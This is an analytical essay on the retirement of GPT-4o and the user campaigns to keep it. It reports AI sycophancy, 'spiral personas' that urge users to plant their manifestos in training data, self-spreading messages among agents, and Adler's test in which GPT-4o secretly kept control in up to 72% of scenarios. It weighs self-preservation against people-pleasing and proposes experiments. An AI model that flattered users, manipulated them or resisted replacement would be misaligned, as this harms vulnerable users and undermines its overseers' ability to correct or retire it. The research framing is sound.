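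Few #keep4o posts discussed moving to another service. Many users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o, so an imitation on another service wouldn't be the same companion. OpenAI still had the model and could restore it in a day, so it was reasonable to try protesting.

### Pleas written with GPT-4o

During the August protest, an OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon described receiving private messages that asked for GPT-4o's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". In Kellogg's copy of the exchange, another user replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written the messages.

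A model can write such a message without any interest in its own future. Suppose a man tells GPT-4o that he is miserable about losing it and wants to write to OpenAI. A model trained to please users will probably agree that his feelings make sense, ask what he valued most, and draft a moving letter. It would do the same if he wanted to save the local library. It would probably also help him ask OpenAI to delete GPT-4o if he had come to dislike it.

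An agreeable model may also strengthen the user's resolve. The approving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment made people more certain that they had been right in a personal conflict. Nobody has tested whether this also happens when the conflict is with the company that runs the chatbot, but it seems likely.

Models that were not facing removal gave the campaign the same sort of help. The Chinese version of the press release, the #keep4o community's *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), credits Anthropic's Claude with translating and arranging the text. A model that readily follows instructions can also help OpenAI. Campaigners allege that, after announcing the second removal, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to describe the move to a newer model as positive, safe and beneficial.

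The evidence on how many messages GPT-4o wrote is very weak. roon gave no count and seems to have judged by style, which is unreliable because heavy users may pick up a chatbot's phrases. In an invented example, GPT-4o writes 30 of 100 messages and people write the other 70. A reader who suspects 80% of GPT-4o's messages and 20% of the people's messages will suspect 38 in total and be wrong about 14.

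Even an accurate count of the protest messages written with GPT-4o would not show how much it had added to the protest, because people who use a chatbot for most of their writing will use it for these messages too. Nobody knows the important number, which is how many people would have stayed silent without its help. People could also sign a petition without writing anything.

In November 2025, roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, then apologized for the wording. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* explains the argument behind the remark, which was that GPT-4o catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement, and that their campaign was therefore a sign of the problem. VentureBeat calls the mechanism a "loyalty loop", in which people who feel soothed by the model use it more and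 then argue for keeping it.

This is plausible, but people also campaign for things that are good for them, such as the local library. A protest shows that users value a model, but not whether they are better off with it, no matter how many people take part.

### Assurances and the second notice

After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI publicly promised substantial notice before any future removal. At a live question-and-answer session in late October, questions about GPT-4o far outnumbered all others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Altman acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it was harming others, and promised to keep it available to paying adults. Campaigners also quote him as saying that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o".

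In November, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw chatgpt-4o-latest, a chat version of the model, from the API in February. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this applied only to the API and that the company had not announced a schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now had a better personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

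The remark about having no plans didn't by itself commit OpenAI to keeping the model, but breaking the other assurances is harder to excuse. Paying adults lost the model less than four months after Altman had promised to keep it for them, and 15 days is not substantial notice. In August, Platformer had argued that people needed at least several months to switch models.

### What 0.1% means

Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that the published percentage represented about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. Campaigners applied the percentage to a total of about 800 million users, which gives about 800,000 people.

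They also objected that most of those 800 million people didn't pay, so they couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users had access to it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access, or 20 times the published share. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition for the release of the model, adds that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to other models for months. OpenAI did some of this switching for safety, when conversations were sensitive. A daily figure also leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o only at weekends.

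The campaigners were right that the 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. But even if only 5% of users could choose it, 98% of them did not do so on a given day. The objection is therefore a stronger criticism of how OpenAI presented the figure than of its decision to retire the model.

### The second campaign

Signers of the main petition asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT. On February 6, while Altman was a guest on a live podcast, one of the hosts said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming into the chat. Four days later, the #keep4o community issued its press release. The community demanded renewed access to GPT-4o, the release of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a signed apology, and threatened mass subscription cancellations. OpenAI removed the model on February 13 as planned.

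GovTech reported that the petition had 21,900 signatures on February 17. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives 23,930 on October 11. People kept using the hashtag, but the petition gained only about 2,000 signatures in the eight months after the removal.

### The case for keeping it

Many defenders said GPT-4o helped them do things. *4o*, a page on the petition site Change.org, quotes a writer with a spinal cord injury who had feared her cognitive abilities were declining. She was writing again with GPT-4o, which kept track of the text for her. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a carer without friends or family called the model a lifeline. A marketer in Arizona told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide one night in April.

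Campaigners tried to quantify such testimony. #Keep4o Community (2026) reports a survey of 645 people in which 65% of users with disabilities called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid, and 75% of users said their relationships with other people had improved. It compares the model's effect on respondents' lives with that of antidepressants.

The respondents chose to take part in a survey run by the campaign, so the percentages can't be applied to users in general. Disabled people who were content with GPT-5.2 had little reason to answer, and every respondent who had tried it said it didn't meet their accessibility needs. The comparison with antidepressants is also unsound, because drug trials randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo, while this survey asked people about their lives before, during and after stable access to GPT-4o. The survey is still good evidence that some disabled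 people found GPT-4o very useful.

The same document describes the campaigners' analysis of 61,846 posts, which they labeled with the help of a language model. Of the posts with a clear theme, 44% were about OpenAI's power over its models, and the campaigners conclude that the movement was about more than nostalgia. But the most common reason people gave for keeping GPT-4o was a trusted relationship with it. In the posts Lai studied, users also grieved for a companion and demanded a say in the decision.

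The complaint of paternalism has some force, because adults were paying for a service they liked and OpenAI took it away partly for their own good. Campaigners pointed out that the company had advertised the model's emotional appeal in 2024, when Altman marked its launch by posting the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. They felt that OpenAI was now treating users' attachment to the model as a mental health problem. OpenAI conceded in its notice that its newer models still refused requests unnecessarily and gave "overly cautious or preachy responses".

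### The case for retiring it

OpenAI's notice did not mention safety as a reason. But according to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was hard to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models. In early February, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. Lawyers for the victims argue that engagement took priority over safety in the model.

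No court had ruled on the suits' allegations when OpenAI retired the model. The Human Line Project, a support group, has also collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period, so it would have featured in most cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models. A fair comparison would need the rate of such cases per user for each model.

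The critics' argument doesn't depend on GPT-4o harming most of its users. A model that agrees with nearly everything may be pleasant for a novelist and dangerous for someone becoming psychotic, and the company can't reliably tell these users apart. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, contrasts the August reversal with concern about harm to teenagers. GPT-5's more muted tone had been a step toward safety, and the protests partly undid it.

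The two sides' best evidence concerns different people. Removing GPT-4o may have taken something valuable from the disabled writer, and it may also have made a user with delusions safer. Weighing these effects would require knowing how many people are in each situation, and nobody has published a reliable estimate.

### After February 2026

On February 28, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and hundreds of paper cranes. In May, campaigners proposed a "legacy tier", in which subscribers would pay extra for an unchanged GPT-4o with a daily limit on use. The fee would have covered the cost of running the model, but OpenAI would still have been responsible for any harm the model caused.

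The demands became more modest over time. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version so that anyone could run it. Failing that, it wanted a public commitment not to delete the model, similar to one Anthropic has made. On October 7, a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed releasing only the finished model, without the training data or methods. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI had not responded.

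The coalition argued that releasing the model's weights would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. These ratings don't cover emotional dependence or delusions, which were the harms at issue. The March 2025 version was also among the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. If the weights became public, nobody could withdraw the model again.

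Few ordinary users seem to have wanted the weights. The *Save GPT-4o* petition had 472 signatures by October 11, about 2% of the main petition's total. Running a large model requires expensive hardware and some skill, unlike choosing one from a menu.

Developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists when the company withdrew, or planned to withdraw, each version from the API. A later edition of the page adds the shutdown in January 2027.

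| Version | Notice | Removal | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | none | August 7, 2025 | none |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, second removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 3 months |
| May 2024 version in the API | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 6 months |
| August and November 2024 versions in the API | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 (scheduled) | 3 months |

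OpenAI carried out the October shutdown. Days later, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the company had switched off its old GPT-4 and o1 models on October 23. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The January date had not changed as of December 4, when Digital Matters published *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

The last notice looks too short under OpenAI's rules. The company gave three months, but it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It doesn't explain the difference on its page. On October 30, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the company hadn't given the required notice for the January shutdown.

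The general-purpose versions of GPT-4o left in the API after February 17 all date from 2024. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during 2025 could therefore use only older versions for ordinary conversation. People who built their own replacements with the API, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes, may have noticed the difference.

### Why the first campaign succeeded and the second failed

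GPT-4o was the default model on a service with 700 million weekly users until OpenAI removed it in August 2025. Anyone who disliked the change might protest, including people who only wanted their old routines back. By January, most users had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back as an option for subscribers, which probably made the second removal easier because everyone else had time to get used to its successors. The people who still chose GPT-4o were the most attached to it, but there were too few of them to threaten the business.

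By a rough calculation, OpenAI would lose little revenue compared with its existing losses if GPT-4o's users canceled their subscriptions. If 100,000 people used GPT-4o daily, each paid $20 a month and all of them canceled, the company would lose $24 million a year in revenue. With 800,000 people, it would lose $192 million. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to the campaign's press release.

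The first protest was also easier to satisfy. People were angry that OpenAI had given them no warning and no choice, and Altman could meet both complaints by restoring a menu option. In February, the campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep running an old model indefinitely, or to give it away. GPT-4o was becoming poor value too. On VentureBeat's price list, its input costs developers twice as much as GPT-5.1's, and its output costs the same.

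OpenAI's legal risk had also grown. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. If OpenAI had reversed itself a second time, it would have kept offering a model that its own officials thought was hard to make safe, just as a judge was combining the lawsuits against the company.

One success and one failure are too few to measure how much each of these differences mattered. Low usage probably made it easier for OpenAI to remove GPT-4o, and the harm was much of the reason it wanted to.

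The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. The API versions are due to remain available for 11 months after that, despite far less public protest. OpenAI says it gives developers long notice so that they can test a replacement and move their software to it. So developers' practical need for GPT-4o may have kept it running longer than ChatGPT users' affection for it did.

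## How favored traits reach later models

Later models may keep some of a retired model's traits. The company may copy a trait on purpose, or train a new model on the old one's conversations and ratings. Competitors and users may imitate the old model, and text by or about it may enter the training data of models that nobody meant to resemble it. Without these routes, a trait would disappear when its model was retired and would have to arise again in the next one.

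The amount that carries over limits how far selection can go. In the earlier example, the best of five candidates was on average 0.58 standard deviations warmer than its batch. Suppose that a fraction h of the winner's extra warmth carries over to the next batch. The expected warmth after n releases is then

0.58 × (1 + h + h² + … + hⁿ⁻¹).

If all the added warmth carries over (h = 1), five releases add 2.9 standard deviations of warmth. If half carries over (h = 0.5), five releases add only 1.12, and the total can never exceed 1.16, because at that level each new batch loses as much warmth as selection adds. Nobody has published a measurement of h for a commercial chatbot.

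### Deliberate tuning

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, validated users less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Platformer reported that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users that spring, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so a 5% increase meant at least 10 million more daily users.

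Turley had named the model's failure to connect as a problem, and OpenAI was changing the model's manner, though new features can also attract users. In mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", which cleared the way for a friendlier ChatGPT. Users could soon choose a personality for it, such as candid, quirky or friendly. Gizmodo reports that a leaked memo from December, when the alert rose to "code red", promised more personalization.

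In its January 2026 notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that feedback from the subscribers who had wanted the model back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and support for creative work. OpenAI had a reason to stress continuity, since it was telling upset users that their model was going away, and the notice includes no measurements of how warm the three models were. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's help pages, but GPT-5.2 had already taken up the same feedback.

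Engineers who tune a new model this way work from a description of the old model's manner, so they can try to keep the warmth and leave out the flattery. This may be difficult. When Kirk and colleagues steered a model toward warmth, it also became more sycophantic.

Offering several personalities also changes which traits reach later models. A single default has to suit most users, but a company that offers a choice can keep a very warm option for the minority who choose it.

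### Ratings and conversations as training data

Ratings and conversations pass on different things. Ratings pass on users' tastes through a reward model, which is trained on ratings of an old model's answers but can also score the answers of a new one, even one that starts from a fresh base model. For example, training a new model with Meta's predictor of heart reactions would probably make it say goodbye too often, even if it had never trained on the old model's farewells.

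Training a new model on the conversations themselves passes on the old model's wording, including habits that users didn't care about. Suppose an old model opens every reply with "Great question!" and a user gives a thumbs up to its recipe for lentil soup. A new model trained to imitate that reply will learn the opening along with the recipe.

There is good evidence that companies reuse such data. OpenAI traced the April 2025 flattery partly to the weight it had given exchanges that users liked, and Meta refined its social characters over 15 generations with data from real conversations. Neither company has published how much of any trait carried over from one generation to the next.

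### Imitation by rivals and users

A company can train its model on the output of a rival's model. Several companies' assistants have mistakenly identified themselves as ChatGPT, which suggests that their training data included text from or about ChatGPT. The mistake doesn't show that they also learned ChatGPT's manner. Such imitation is another possible reason for the rise in relationship-seeking behavior that Kirk and colleagues found across models.

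Users have also tried to recreate GPT-4o more directly. Some built replacements with OpenAI's API, which can still run older versions of GPT-4o itself. Some organizations kept GPT-4o a little longer in custom chatbots, until April 3, 2026. Once OpenAI shuts down the remaining versions, builders will have to use a different model, which they can give instructions, saved chats or further training. Instructions can reproduce a nickname or a tone, but they won't reproduce habits the user never noticed.

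### Text on the internet

A language model can also acquire a trait from descriptions of it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a base model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, including real and fictional AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them into the assistant. They cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of this.

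The researcher Raymond Douglas argues that personas face a selection pressure because later models learn from text about earlier ones. In early 2025, some chatbots told users that they were conscious and wanted to survive, and they often called themselves Nova. People posted these conversations and argued about them, which added to the text about Nova that later models could learn from. Douglas imagines a counterpart called Stella, which also believes it is conscious but denies this to the user and asks them to delete the conversation. Stella could be just as common as Nova, but almost nobody would write about it. Later models would learn more about vocal and provocative personas than about discreet ones, even if no persona intended this.

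Some personas have returned in this way. Douglas reports that Meta's Llama models can readily play Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that drew wide press coverage in 2023. Anthropic found that an early version of one of its models had picked up details from published transcripts of a safety experiment in which an older Claude model lied to protect its values.

Even a little text may be enough to influence later models. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that academics invented an eye disease in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, after which chatbots described the disease to users as real. But a chatbot that searches the web could have found the papers without training on them.

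The best test of this route is an experiment by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. For two versions, they added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly or well, which made up about 1% of the data. They then had each model choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios involving behaviors such as deception, sycophancy and self-preservation. The added documents covered only some of the scenarios.

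| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary web text did only slightly better than chance on the covered scenarios. Adding documents about good behavior had a large and lasting effect. After all four models went through the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the last version chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the first.

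The documents about bad behavior had much less effect, and none on scenarios they didn't cover. After post-training, the model trained on these documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Training on a lot of text about a trait therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished assistant will have it.

### Lopez's survey of spiral personas

In September 2025, the researcher Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a survey of AI personas that seemed to be spreading from user to user. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. Many people described a character that had "awakened" in their chats. These characters, which Lopez calls spiral personas, shared an unusual set of interests, including spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness.

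The typical case developed over several months. In April 2025, a user reported that ChatGPT had awakened. In May, the user posted the persona's manifesto to forums about AI sentience. By June, the user and the persona were working on a project together. Some pairs wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, or "spores", files that record one persona so that a user can restore it elsewhere. Others campaigned for AI rights or started forums. Many manifestos were explicitly meant to put these ideas into the training data of later models. By July, AI was writing almost everything some accounts posted. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o.

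Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them produced a persona of the right sort. A persona that began on GPT-4o could thus reappear on its successor in minutes, without any retraining, though Lopez judged the likeness by feel. The research group CivAI found that users had also moved spiral personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*

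These posts show that spiral personas exist and roughly when they became popular, but not how common they are among users. Lopez looked for people who had posted about their personas, so the survey would miss any persona that behaved like Stella. The survey therefore exaggerates how often spiral personas urge people to publish. CivAI's finding that about 30% of the personas it tracked went on to organize a project may have the same bias.

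Lopez traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was also handling 65% of ChatGPT queries, according to a figure Lopez cites. The timing is better evidence. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after the March 27 update, though a popular seed could also have caused that rise.

The similarity of the personas is hard to interpret. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) points out that the models trained on largely the same text and that users copied prompts from each other, so a thousand similar personas provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations. It proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral text and one without.

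TechRepublic reports that Lopez has since drawn similar behavior from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024. That model can't have learned the behavior from the 2025 posts. The older text that all these models share must already contain most of what is needed to produce a spiral persona, so finding one in a new model is weak evidence that the model inherited it from GPT-4o.

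There may also be too little spiral text to affect later models much. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025. If each had put 50,000 words online, the total would be 500 million words, or 0.005% of a training set of ten trillion. Tice and colleagues added 200 times that share. However, research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in training data, suggests that the number of planted documents can matter more than their share. Such a small amount might teach a model to continue spiral text when a user supplies some, without changing how it talks to other users.

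### Which part replicates

In a second essay, *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas applies the biology of parasites to Lopez's cases. Douglas argues that what replicates is a pattern of text, which can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A gentle persona that sincerely wants to cooperate can therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. Even a persona's real distress might spread the pattern, because distress moves people to act.

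Parasites face a trade-off, since taking more from a host can help them reproduce but may kill the host too soon. Douglas expects the balance to depend on how a pattern spreads:

- In a long relationship with one user, the pattern needs the user to keep coming back. This favors mild harm, or devotion that stops short of a breakdown.
- When users recruit others online, they only have to stay well enough to post. This allows more harm, and a public crisis may even attract attention.
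- When a pattern spreads through training data, the user only has to upload the text. This route tolerates the most harm.
- When AI systems pass the pattern to each other, nothing selects against harm to people.

One commenter on Lopez's essay objected that describing these cases as parasitism leaves out what the users believe. Many believe that the persona is a conscious being in trouble, and they post its messages to help it. Describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches would leave out what Christians believe in the same way. Another commenter replied that a claim can spread whether or not it is true. That is correct, but predicting which claims will spread still requires knowing why people find them convincing.

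The argument about harm also depends on there being many rounds of competition between variants. A seed can go through a round in days, but text that has to wait for a new base model may get only one or two rounds a year, too few for a pattern to adapt to that route.

Experiments with AI agents support the distinction between the pattern and its content. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and repeatedly revise messages meant to persuade agents to pass them on. They tested the messages on chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Some messages kept spreading just as well after losing their original meaning. One was originally about the agents' dependence on American technology, but after several agents had passed it on, it was about their dependence on x86 processors and the Linux operating system.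 Messages with instructions to copy them word for word changed much less.

Agents that had saved the message in their own instruction file passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. If an agent passes the message on with probability p at each meeting, the message spreads when each agent meets more than 1/p others, which is about two at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate.

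Agents also pick up ideas outside the laboratory. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that adopted another agent's religious vocabulary and kept using it across sessions. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start self-spreading messages on Moltbook, but no evidence of great success.

### Douglas's predictions in late 2026

The first of Douglas's four predictions was that variants would specialize by route, which Douglas proposed checking in late 2026. Continued uniformity, or personas that used several routes at once, would count against the theory. Lopez's cases already combined private relationships, public forums and manifestos aimed at training data. In August 2026, *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* still described a convergence of themes, centered on the spiral. This evidence leans against the prediction,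 although much of it concerns cases from 2025. Douglas also expected specialization to take longer if the phenomenon stayed small, which it may have done. Brinsa (2026) draws on reporting by The Verge in *A Religion With No Church* and writes that many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement.

The second prediction was that features that help a pattern spread, such as a desire for continuity and advocacy for AI rights, would persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols would drift. The imagery has been more stable than predicted. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, talk of consciousness, resonance and mirrors kept appearing in messages about unrelated subjects. Douglas had acknowledged that the imagery might itself help the pattern spread. Alternatively, the model writing the messages may have learned this style from spiral text online.

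Third, Douglas expected patterns to evolve ways around countermeasures within months. But in experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, and the warning still worked when the researchers evolved new messages to overcome it. Companies' efforts to suppress spiral personas in public chatbots may turn out differently.

Douglas was least sure of the fourth prediction, that cases would mostly be either very mild or very harmful. Testing it would require measuring harm across a representative set of cases, which neither Lopez nor CivAI had. The experiments do count against the related claim that nothing selects against harm when AI systems spread a pattern among themselves. Harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones because some models refused to pass them on. Claude Haiku 4.5 spread none of the harmful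 ideologies, though Gemini 3 Flash spread several, including one about AI supremacy.

So far, the comparison with parasites has described the 2025 cases better than it has predicted later ones. The table compares the routes, including messages between AI agents. These messages can carry a pattern to a new model if the agent keeps its files. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | What is copied | How faithfully | How fast | Evidence |
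|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate tuning | A description of the old model's manner | Loosely, since staff choose what to keep | Months | Good: OpenAI confirms it for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
| Reused ratings | Users' tastes | Fairly well, with the reward model's errors | Weeks to months | Good that companies do it; no measure of what survives |
| Reused conversations | The old model's wording and habits | Closely, where the new model imitates them | Weeks to months | Good for Meta's characters; no measure of what survives |
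| Imitation by rivals | Another model's answers | Unknown | Months | Weak for GPT-4o's warmth |
| Recreation by users | The model itself, or prompts and saved chats | Exactly through the API, otherwise roughly | Minutes to days | Good that users do it; weak on how close the copies are |
| Text on the internet | Examples and descriptions of a persona | Poorly in detail | A year or so | Good in a controlled experiment; untested for spiral personas |
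| Messages between AI agents | Text in prompts and files | Closely if word for word, otherwise it drifts | Minutes | Good in experiments; weak outside them |

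## Whether a model can entrench itself without goals

A pattern of text can spread from one model to another without either model aiming to spread it. Whether a model can make itself hard to withdraw without aiming to is a separate question. The argument that it can has five steps, and the evidence from GPT-4o supports some of them better than others.

| Step | Support from the GPT-4o case |
|---|---|
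| 1. User feedback favors behavior that produces attachment | Partial: users preferred a flattering version, but the test did not measure attachment |
| 2. The company trains on this feedback or uses it to choose versions, so the behavior becomes more common | Good, for flattery in April 2025 |
| 3. Some users become attached to the model | Good, though flattery may not be the cause |
| 4. These users resist when the company removes or changes the model | Good |
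| 5. The system becomes costly to remove | Good for August 2025, weak for February 2026 |

None of these steps requires GPT-4o to have been trying to stay in use. If they all hold, GPT-4o entrenched itself without having that goal, because its own behavior made it harder to remove.

The weakest part of the argument is the connection between flattery and attachment. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model except perhaps the original, which the paper leaves out of the comparison. Many people never changed the default, as Willison noted when GPT-5 came out, and they might have grown attached to any model after talking to it for more than a year. The trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids this problem by assigning warm and cold versions at random, but people with warm versions ended up only six points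 sadder, a much milder reaction than protest.

The argument also doesn't show that flattery spreads *because* it makes models hard to remove. For that to be true, models that inspire loyalty would have to stay in service longer than others, and pass on more of their traits as a result, over many retirements. The history of one model can't establish such a pattern, though it can support the weaker claim that flattery wins good ratings and makes a model hard to remove as a side effect.

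### Two explanations of GPT-4o's return

In an online discussion about AI safety, one participant said GPT-4o had resisted shutdown in real life, since its users got it back after OpenAI switched it off. Another participant asked people to separate two hypotheses. On the self-preservation hypothesis, GPT-4o acted strategically across many conversations to stay in use. On the people-pleasing hypothesis, OpenAI tuned the model to please, people liked it, and they protested when OpenAI was about to withdraw it. The second participant favored the people-pleasing hypothesis and warned that if people blurred the two now, others might not take them seriously when an AI really did preserve itself on purpose.

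The first participant accepted the distinction and supposed that people-pleasing explained most of what happened, but thought the episode had still demonstrated a dangerous capacity to influence people. A more strategic AI could use the same capacity. Someone could train it into a model, or a later model could imitate what it had read about GPT-4o.

Other participants thought the two hypotheses were incomplete. One said that an agreeable model also helps with the protest, because it encourages whatever the user already wants. This is probably true, but it fits the people-pleasing hypothesis just as well.

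Another suggested that some instances of GPT-4o, but not others, had tried to prevent the shutdown, for example by drafting emails to OpenAI's researchers. This is probably true in a weak sense, because ChatGPT has so many conversations that a few will contain almost anything. If GPT-4o pleaded for its survival in one conversation in 100,000, then 100 million conversations would contain 1,000 pleas, some of which might move the people who read them. But they would amount to a strategy only if GPT-4o tended to act this way whenever it would help.

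A third reply was that models might be selected for resisting shutdown, whether or not they mean to, and that this should count as a kind of resistance. This is a useful warning about the future. Applied to GPT-4o, it is the stronger claim described above, and it needs many more cases to support it.

### What would tell them apart

A people-pleasing model would probably help with any campaign, while a self-preserving one would probably help more when its own survival is at stake. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask a model to write four letters: one to keep the model in service, one to retire it, and the same two letters about a different model. Readers would rate how persuasive each letter was.

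Suppose the letters about the other model both score 70, the letter for keeping the model itself scores 80, and the letter for retiring it scores 50. The model's bias toward itself is then (80 − 50) − (70 − 70) = 30 points. A people-pleasing model should have a bias of about zero. The letters about the other model are needed because it may be easier to write a moving letter for keeping something than for retiring it.

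A score of 30 would not be enough to show that the model is acting strategically, because fiction is full of machines that beg for their lives and the model could have learned from it to write such pleas well. Researchers could next tell the model that protests make companies retire models sooner. A strategic model should then advise users against protesting, while a model with a habit of pleading should keep pleading.

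OpenAI could also look at its own records. GPT-4o finished training before the company announced its removal, so it could learn of the removal only from a user, a web search or stored notes about a user. The records would strongly support the self-preservation hypothesis if GPT-4o often looked for this news and raised it with people who had come for unrelated help, such as with a spreadsheet, but would weaken it if users nearly always raised the subject and asked for the letter.

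Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler ran a related test, iAfrica reports. He asked GPT-4o to play safety-critical software, such as a program for scuba divers, and gave it the option of replacing itself with safer software or secretly staying in control. It declined to hand over control in up to 72% of scenarios. The result depended heavily on how Adler framed the situation, and in some cases the model put the user's safety first. GPT-4o would evidently play a program that keeps itself in use, but it was playing a role, and a firm aim of staying in use should have depended less on the framing.

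Sad or pleading text is even weaker evidence. Wu recounts that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the presentation of GPT-5, so any sorrow in the text was a response to that request.

For now, the people-pleasing hypothesis is the better explanation. It accounts for the affection, the protest and the letters, and it requires only the kind of training that OpenAI has described.

### The selection criterion applied to flattery

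According to the behavioral selection model, the account of "cognitive patterns" introduced earlier, selection favors a pattern to the extent that the pattern's actions cause it to have influence in deployment (when the model is in real use). A pattern has influence if the model would act differently without it. This criterion depends only on the actions' effects, so it works under either hypothesis and can be applied without knowing whether the pattern aims at anything.

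The comparison for flattery is between a model that flatters and the same model without the habit. Users give flattering answers a thumbs up, and training on those ratings strengthens the habit. Flattery can also help a version win an A/B test, and it may make users attached enough to defend the model. But it can get the model withdrawn, as happened to version HH in April 2025.

In an invented example, a released version normally stays in service for 120 days, but the company withdraws it after four days if its flattery causes a scandal.

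| Version | Chance of release | Chance of a scandal | Expected days in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 1% | 48 |
| Mildly flattering | 60% | 10% | 65 |
| Very flattering | 70% | 50% | 43 |

Selection favors mild flattery in this example, and a very flattering version does worse than a plain one. OpenAI's experience looks similar, since HH lasted a few days and the less flattering GG stayed until August. But two versions are weak evidence, and OpenAI also had other reasons for keeping GG.

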